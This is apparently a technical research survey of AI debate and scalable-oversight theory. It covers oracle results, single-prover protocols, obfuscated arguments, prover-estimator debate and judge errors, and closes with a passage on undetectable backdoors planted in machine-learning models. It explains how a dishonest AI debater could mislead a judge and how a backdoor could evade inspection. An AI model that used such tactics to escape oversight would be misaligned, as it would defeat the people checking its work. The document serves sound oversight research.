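IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can convince a verifier of as much as debate can, but the result fails once the parties consult an oracle such as human judgement, because its proof relies on rewriting logic as algebra. The verifier writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, "not $x$" with $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These expressions match ordinary logic when every variable is 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers. In arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, "$x$ or $y$" with $x=5$ and $y=3$ comes to $1-(-4)(-2)=-7$, which is the same as 4. These extra values have no logical meaning, but they give the verifier many more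 points at which to test the prover. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable can agree at no more than $d$ points, so a verifier that works modulo a prime much larger than $d$ and tests a random point will almost certainly catch a false claim.

Now suppose that one of the brackets is a question for a lawyer, such as whether a contract would be fair with clause $x$ and without clause $y$. She can answer for all four combinations of the two clauses, but not for a contract that contains clause $x$ five times and clause $y$ three times, modulo 11. Mathematicians could define a value for that case from her answers about ordinary contracts, but with 100 optional clauses, calculating it would require all $2^{100}$ of her answers.

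A cleverer proof would not help in general. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 theorem that separates IP from PSPACE, with probability one, when all parties can query a random oracle, a function whose answer to each question is chosen at random and then fixed.

Debate avoids the problem because the judge looks at the brackets only after Alice and Bob have set every variable to true or false, so the lawyer only gets questions about ordinary contracts. In 2025, Irving and Marshall drew a rule of thumb from this for cases where the verifier is something like a person: a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it holds even with an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes this rule. Irving and Marshall allowed that other techniques could work where a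 stricter verifier is available, and that someone might find an exception.

Following the rule changes what kind of provers the verifier needs:

| Class | Provers needed if the problem has an exact definition | Provers needed if everyone consults an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two who compete |
| NEXP | Two who cannot talk to each other | Two who compete and can cross-examine each other |
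| RE | Two who share entangled quantum particles | Two who compete and can use pointers into an unlimited memory |

RE is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". The best-known example is determining whether a given program ever stops.

The results in the oracle column depend on stronger assumptions about the provers. The verifier has to rely on them really competing, and on the one defending the truth playing well enough to win. With an exact definition, she is safe whatever the provers do, and even two colluding provers can't fool her as long as they can't communicate freely.

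### Making do with one prover

Debate needs two equally able systems that both have good reason to compete, and one of them has to be truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this. Two copies of a model are equally able, but if the model has learned to deceive, both copies have too. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a single-prover proof system that still relativises.

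No such system can work for every computation. Barbara and colleagues proved that if a computation takes $t$ steps and can consult a random oracle at each one, a verifier cannot in general check the result with substantially fewer than $t$ queries to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length and only needs protection against provers with limited computing power. For example, if the question is whether a contract has an even number of unfair clauses, a wrong answer about any one clause changes the result, so the verifier has to check every clause herself.

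Chen and colleagues get around this by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether most of a million customer complaints are justified, and about 70% of them are. Changing 1% of the individual judgements makes no difference. The simplest of their protocols then goes as follows:

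1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
2. The prover sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. Changing the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint would mean breaking the cryptography.
3. The prover convinces the verifier that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right. A standard method, which Joe Kilian published in 1992, can do this, because with the answers written down as data the rest of the computation has an exact definition.
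4. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle herself.

If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the result is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that the verifier's sample of $2/\varepsilon$ answers misses them all is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is below $1/e^2$, or about 14%. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, people answer 200 questions instead of the million in the full computation. If they answer 1,000, a cheating prover escapes detection less than once in 20,000 attempts.

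All this assumes that the prover cannot break the cryptography, which is awkward when the prover is an AI system that may be better at breaking codes than any human. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are safe against provers with unlimited computing power. These take many more rounds, and the number of questions for people grows with the number of layers in the computation. Each layer's questions depend on answers from earlier layers.

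It is less clear how many important tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single answer has little value. But they introduce the problem with the example of a legal contract, where one bad passage is enough to change the verdict. They suggest that taking the majority view of several people could make many tasks robust.

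This doesn't seem to help with the contract. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and five lawyers check each one, giving 5,000 answers. Three wrong answers about the same passage can change the verdict, so the verdict is safe only if at most two of the 5,000 are wrong. That makes $\varepsilon$ 0.0004, and the protocol then requires 5,000 questions, as many as the lawyers already answered. Random spot checks are a poor way to find a single error in a long document, whereas an opponent in a debate can point straight to it. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust or could be made so.

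Chen and colleagues also show that one prover is enough for any computation if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to query the oracle at only one random point, for the same reason that random points work in the proof of IP = PSPACE. The drawback is also the same: she must be able to query the oracle at points that don't correspond to any ordinary question. They have databases in mind, because there is a standard way to extend any database to a polynomial. They hope eventually to cover any oracle that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which may or may not include human judgement.

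In both settings, the verifier must know exactly which computation she wants done and lacks only the time to do it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody can write a procedure for. These are often the tasks people would most like to give to a superhuman system.

### How much does the judge have to read?

A judge limited to polynomial time might still have to read far more than a human could. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest side plays perfectly. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

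The main tool is a form of cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates, each with two inputs, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, then its two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, which take three more. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits out of more than a million.

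The same trick works on the judge of any other debate. If the judge would normally read a long transcript and do a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation for her, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. This turns any debate with a polynomial-time judge into one where she reads only $O(\log n)$ bits, which is at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length $n$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE where the machine also receives a polynomial-length "advice" string that depends only on the length of the input.

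The proof of the other direction uses the fact that a judge who reads only $a \log_2 n$ bits can look at no more than about $n^a$ different places across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can leave out every round she would never look at. A polynomial-size table can then list which bit she reads next after each sequence of bits, along with her final decision, and this table serves as the advice.

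The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, she must be able to check any of them, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ queries. Letting her pick bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most three queries.

For an input of a million bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries to settle any question that depends on the whole input, and may need more because the constant in $O(\log n)$ varies from problem to problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure. Their own bound comes to about 63 if the circuit has $n^3$ gates, though 63 bits is still very little to read.

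It would also be very hard to prove that a judge needs many more than $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose someone proved that she needs at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits for some problem in NP. If a circuit with $s$ gates solves the problem, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are always enough, so every such circuit would have to satisfy $\log_2 s + 3 \geq \log_2 n + 6$, and therefore have at least $8n$ gates. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that particular problems need large circuits, and the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is only about $5n$ gates. Proving even this small a limit on debate would therefore be a breakthrough in a central area of complexity theory.

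The theorem counts bits rather than a person's time. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows an exact procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens with weaker debaters and what happens when some steps are questions about human values.

Steps of that kind would make the judge's mistakes much more harmful. The outcome of these debates depends on a single check, and a debater chooses which one. If the judge would get just one step in a million wrong, a dishonest Bob who knows her well can point to that step and win. The single-prover protocol tolerates mistakes much better, since a robust computation gives the right result even if people get a few of the answers wrong.

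## Can the honest side win without far more computing power than the dishonest side?

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that when Alice makes a false argument, Bob can always tell which part of it is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may be sure Alice is wrong but unable to find her mistake. If he challenges the wrong part, he loses. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters could build such arguments on purpose, and much of the theory of debate since then is meant to deal with them.

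### The experiments of 2020

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates on physics questions between people in front of human judges. At first, dishonest debaters had several easy ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block each one. Some debaters avoided the weak points of their argument, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others shifted the meaning of a word partway through, which cross-examination stopped. Scoring by wins alone also rewarded exaggeration. If the honest debater correctly says a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest answer looks better 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities.

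The researchers found no rule that stopped the obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater says the number has prime factors, and offers a test for primes with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. The dishonest debater then splits whichever half the honest debater challenges, and keeps doing so. After twenty splits there would be about a million ranges, and at most two would contain a factor, so a judge who looked at one range would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

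The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying "I don't know which step is wrong, but one of them must be." The judge then has two long arguments. Every step she checks in the honest one is correct, and so is nearly every step she could check in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist, whereas if a short proof had a flaw, someone would probably have found it. The physics arguments worried them more. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To build one, a debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true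 if their answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and implies their answer, and repeats the process one level down.

The recipe works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest side picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The dishonest side can then split each of the two in a similar way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, and anyone who is unsure about the statements introduced along the way has no idea which one it is.

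The honest arguments in the experiments were also long, and they depended on small differences in confidence. Two honest trees had about 30 statements each when less than half filled in, and the largest disagreement over any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even 99% certainty about each statement isn't enough for a long argument. If 100 steps must all be right and each independently has a 99% chance, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right.

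Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might take more computing power than any debater has. The experiments showed that people could create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, on questions nobody had chosen for the purpose. The evidence is a set of worked examples without a count of wins and losses, so it shows that debaters can use the tactic but not how often it would succeed.

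Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes had been too high. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debater could check in full. With polynomial-time debaters, debate can solve only problems in MA, which is NP with a verifier who may toss coins, instead of those in PSPACE or NEXP. Much of what experts know can't be checked this way. A specialist can be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience and still be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into sub-questions that the assistant can't answer.

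They thought a judge could still trust two kinds of argument, those small enough for the debaters to search thoroughly and those robust enough that only many errors could overturn them.

### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks for a flaw by going through every step and predicting what a person would say about it, which takes hardly more computing power than Alice needs. He then points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest side needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people have to answer does not depend on $T$.

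Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

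Small errors can now add up, so Alice could shade each of 10,000 probabilities by an amount too small to notice and still change the final answer. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is $K$-Lipschitz, which means that changing each probability of a human answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by less than $K\delta$. The judge needs on the order of $K^2$ questions. If all $T$ steps of an argument matter, $K$ is about $T$, and the protocol takes more work than checking every step. It saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, or well below 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps.

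The constants are also very large. Even with $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol must measure the disputed probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples of human judgement. The theorem helps predict how the required work grows, but anyone who built such a system would have to settle for a much looser tolerance.

A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the human-checkable argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned a fast shortcut from its training data. Justifying the shortcut in steps that people can follow might take as many steps as there are items in the data. In theory the human-checkable argument is only polynomially longer than the model's own reasoning, but that can still be far too long to write out.

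Alice can write far less if she expands only the step that Bob challenges. If her reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would expand into 1,000 human-sized ones, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob must choose that step before he sees any of them expanded, which brings back the problem of the obfuscated argument, because Alice may have filled her reasoning with questions that neither of them can answer.

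The post explores letting Bob test Alice with related problems that he has built so that he knows the answers. For example, he could multiply two primes and ask her to find them. If she can't, she has no good reason to claim she knows that another number has no factors in a given range. The idea works for only some kinds of problem.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes Bob's job easier. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice picks the part they debate next. The first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. They are co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version.

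The debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer draws answers to the sub-claims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. If Alice named the right direction, she gains on average the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If she named the wrong one, she loses the same amount. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
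5. Alice picks one of the sub-claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. At the bottom, a person's judgement replaces the computer's draw.

Suppose Bob says a claim is 90% likely, then gives its sub-claims probabilities that imply it is 60% likely. Alice gains 0.3 on average if she said 90% was too high, and loses 0.3 on average if she said it was too low. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

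The weight on these amounts grows by a factor of $\rho$ at each level of the debate. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1 for the human check. Alice can also earn 1/256 at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

To see why lying earns nothing on average, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob runs a primality test and puts the chance that it is prime at zero. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his first estimate, because the ten claims cannot all be true. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the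 range is empty and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it holds the factor and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor was that Bob's odds did not reflect.

The general proof builds a suitable Bob step by step. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a method that can tell his probabilities from the truth on average, he shifts them to remove her advantage, then does the same for the next method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that after a limited number of shifts, no method gives Alice more than a small advantage, whose size they can choose in advance. Since each shift adds only a little to Bob's work, the finished Bob is reasonably efficient.

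Nobody can carry out this construction, because each shift requires the true answers. The theorem therefore proves only that an efficient Bob exists, so developers would have to hope training finds one. This Bob also works only against the particular Alice he was built for, and only on average over many questions. In the example, Alice gains a little on nine numbers out of ten.

### Which honest arguments survive?

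Bob can misuse the same odds against an honest Alice. Suppose her number is prime, and she argues this by going through the same ten ranges. A lying Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one range hides a factor. He is completely wrong about the claim but only 10% wrong about each range. If Alice splits a range into ten again, he can cut his error to 1%. With $\rho = 4$, the weights grow only fourfold at each level, which is never enough to make up for his shrinking error.

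An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which Bob can't spread his error so thinly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold for every $\varepsilon$, however the errors depend on one another. The ten-range argument is $\rho$-stable only if $\rho$ is at least 10, and an argument with 100 steps that must all be right needs a $\rho$ of 100.

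If the argument is stable, a Bob who is wrong about the claim must be at least $1/\rho$ times as wrong about some sub-claim. Alice follows that sub-claim down. His error may shrink by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, but the reward for exposing it grows by the same factor. Eventually he has to give odds that contradict his earlier ones, or the human judge contradicts him. With $d$ levels, the guarantees are

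$$\text{honest Alice's average reward} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any Alice's average reward} \le \frac{\Pr[\text{her answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The guarantee requires an honest Alice to know the answers to all the sub-claims and have a stable argument, except on a small share of questions. Bob can make $\eta$ as small as he likes by using more computing power. The upper limit holds whether or not Alice's argument is stable. Instability puts only usefulness at risk, because a correct but unstable argument may lose.

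Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only if each claim has very few sub-claims. Their bound on his size is proportional to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims. $2^{3q}$ is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, $\eta$ also has to be below 1/256, so $1/\eta^2$ is more than 65,000. The proof gives only an upper limit, and a trained Bob might be far smaller, but nobody has shown that he would be.

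### Checking a random piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems without requiring Bob to give odds. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each of them yes or no. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or chooses a sub-claim to debate next.

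Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing which papers are bad, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and find a lie at least a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the result. Bob would then find it with a random pick only one time in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. Under the new protocol, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

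Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from the theory of query complexity, called fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Call a set $B$ of sub-claims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight for which every critical set weighs at least 1:

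$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every critical set } B.$$

With 66 of 99 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is just under 4. With 50 of 99, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1, and the total is 50. An argument that needs every one of its $q$ sub-claims has a sensitivity of $q$. This is the same number as the $\rho$ of prover-estimator debate. The robustness condition that lets Chen and colleagues do without a second debater is a special case, because a result that stays the same when any 1% of the answers are wrong has a sensitivity of at most 100.

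Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set. That set has weight at least 1, and the total weight is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. The probability that he does so at all $d$ levels, so that a false answer reaches the human judge, is at least $1/\rho^d$.

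With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate. If the debaters run 293 debates on the question, she wins them all less than 1% of the time, and the judge answers only 293 questions. The full tree, with 99 sub-claims at every step, has 970,299 questions at the bottom.

An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument wins whatever Bob does. Bob's method works against every Alice and on every individual question, whereas in prover-estimator debate he needs a strategy made for his particular opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule the number of critical sets can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims.

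They also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, all the questions at the bottom are different, and the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Even if the checker sees the whole tree and talks to Alice as much as it likes, it needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of levels. For three levels with $\rho = 4$ and 99% reliability, it needs at least 63 questions.

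The proof identifies a small set of human answers that the checker is unlikely to query but that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. The checker will usually get the same answers to its queries whether or not that set is changed, so it can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. This applies to every argument, not only to specially constructed bad ones.

The bound applies to the total number of questions from Bob and the judge, and Bob's predictions of what a person would say count as questions, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate. A contract with 1,000 essential passages has a sensitivity of 1,000, and someone has to consider all of them. In doubly-efficient debate Bob does nearly all of that work, which is feasible for 1,000 passages but not for the enormous arguments that recursion was meant to handle.

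Li and colleagues conclude that to go further, theorists have to stop treating human judgement as a black box. The proof of IP = PSPACE depends on looking inside the computation, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement in the same way. They leave open whether a milder assumption about people would help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

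### Barnes's objection

Barnes had made a related point more than a year earlier. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she replied in the comments that the technical work had really impressed her, but that she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and still accept the honest arguments that look the same. A protocol that requires stability rejects those too. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps that title, although its abstract says only that the protocol would "mitigate" the problem.

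Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, thought that most people who knew of the problem should see the result as significant. Many of them had presumably feared that a dishonest debater could win, and the theorem reduces this to the risk that an honest one can't. Both of them seem to be right. The protocol removes the danger that a dishonest debater wins, but the examples from 2020 concern the remaining risk that an honest debater can't win.

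Barnes saw two ways debate could still work. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She acknowledged that her own debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might find a protocol for telling when debaters understand a subject well enough to find a flaw if there were one. For example, a mathematician can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about primality is right, but no one has a comparable feel for where the factors of a large number lie.

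Irving agreed with her. He said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had lacked the power to detect the problem. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She was less excited about further pure theory, though she thought work combining theory with experiments could help.

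Li and colleagues' lower bound largely supports Barnes. If an honest argument is both large and unstable, and human judgement is a black box, no set of rules will make the argument easy to check. No theorem yet describes a debater with real insight into where a flaw would be, but such a debater isn't limited to asking about one human judgement after another, so the bound doesn't rule out her second hope.

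How much the stability condition matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Most mathematical proofs are not stable, since every step has to be right, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks formal proofs. For other subjects, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. The construction uses majority votes, as John von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. People then have to judge whether the evidence is independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. It adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

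Pfau proposed a test on a question where independent evidence is hard to imagine. Two debaters can see a textbook proof that the judge can't, and they argue about whether the textbook's proof of theorem X uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater may present a different but correct proof, so the honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear.

In the same discussion, Irving named two further requirements. First, Alice must know the answers to her own sub-claims. Otherwise she could turn any question into algebra, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, and get plenty of stable evidence that neither debater could evaluate. Second, Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, which is why both should be copies of the same model or very similar models. If Alice is much stronger, she may find arguments that Bob cannot rebut.

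### When the judge is wrong

These theorems treat the human answer at the bottom as correct. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time in the 293 debates above, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one. The judge could count her losses instead of rejecting her after the first, but reliably telling her apart from a liar would then take many more debates, because she would lose 1% of them and a liar might lose only about 2.5%. Researchers can reduce random errors by asking several people, but this doesn't help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

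Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, asked what happens if people tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt claims that sound negative. They might accept "nine patients in ten come to no harm" but reject the equivalent "one patient in ten comes to harm". Alice chooses the wording, so she can profit whether Bob gives contradictory odds that match the judge's answers or consistent odds that don't. Irving replied that debate is a quick way of evaluating an enormous process of human reasoning, so if bias makes that process unsafe, an accurate debate is unsafe too. He was particularly concerned about using debate to supervise automated safety research, since people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

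Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025) proposes a partial defence. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives his changes.

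But the fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might get only one ordinary question in 1,000 wrong, while trained debaters steer every debate to the questions people get wrong. Developers can see which questions their debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly. The choice of questions to rewrite is also too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, who says for each question whether he would reject the judge's answer. Cliff would have to work out a great deal before he knew where the debate would go.

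One commenter doubted that anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions to which nobody knows the right answer, and gave an example in which the defence goes too far. In the example, the judge can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite the judge's answers to every relevant question, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the judge. She could lose a debate about a single drug or bridge in the same way.

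The reply was that developers could sometimes estimate $\varepsilon$ by paying for better answers from larger teams with more time. It also suggested, with the concession that this "isn't amazing", raising $\varepsilon$ until debate stopped being useful for the task and then lowering it a little. This second method would set $\varepsilon$ by how large it can be while debate remains useful, which might have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

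Judges' biases also affect existing evidence. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that simple oversight protocols help people check AI systems. They concluded that part of the benefit probably came from judges who knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

A debate can be harmful even if its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can report accurately enough for the judge to reach the right answer while still disclosing information about a different question that the judge never asked.

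## Can a hidden behaviour in a model be impossible to detect?

A debate tests one answer at a time. A model could argue honestly in every debate and still behave differently on a rare input nobody has tried, so developers also want to inspect the model itself. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no efficient inspection can reveal whether the model has such a hidden behaviour.

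### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back, and the model does well. But the company may have trained it to approve anyone who alters the last digits of the requested amount in a certain way, and may be selling that trick to applicants. Such applications are so rare that the bank's test will almost certainly not include one.

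The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model $h$. The dishonest one returns a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can reverse the model's answer by making a small change to the input. Suppose someone tosses a coin, trains a model by one procedure or the other, and hands it to an inspector who doesn't have the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time test $A$ that the inspector might run,

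$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

This is computational indistinguishability again, with $n$ as the security parameter, so the inspector does hardly better than guessing. An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower a model's accuracy, because the inspector could detect it by measuring accuracy. An inspector with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can read all its weights.

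The black-box theorem covers every kind of model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), any training procedure can be altered to plant a backdoor that can't be detected by querying the model. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. Someone who reads the weights may notice that the model has a backdoor, but can't efficiently find an input that triggers it.

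The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover two methods for training networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and learns only how to combine its outputs. For the method called Random Fourier Features, no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, provided certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. For a similar network built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, the assumption is that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Quanta Magazine (2023) described the focus on relatively simple models as one trade-off of the work's mathematical rigour.

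Networks in practical use have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called their white-box result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They did show that any network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. A client therefore can't rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor, although a network that never changes during training would be suspicious.

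Auditing the training process may not be enough either. In the white-box theorems, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even if the company proved to the bank that it had run the right program, the bank would still need to supply the random numbers or have some other guarantee that they were genuine.

The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about a trained model. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, meaning inputs on which a tiny change produces a wrong answer. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, there are other models that no efficient test can distinguish from these, but that have an adversarial example next to every input. Any efficient test that certifies the robust models would therefore also certify the backdoored ones.

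### From planted backdoors to models that wait

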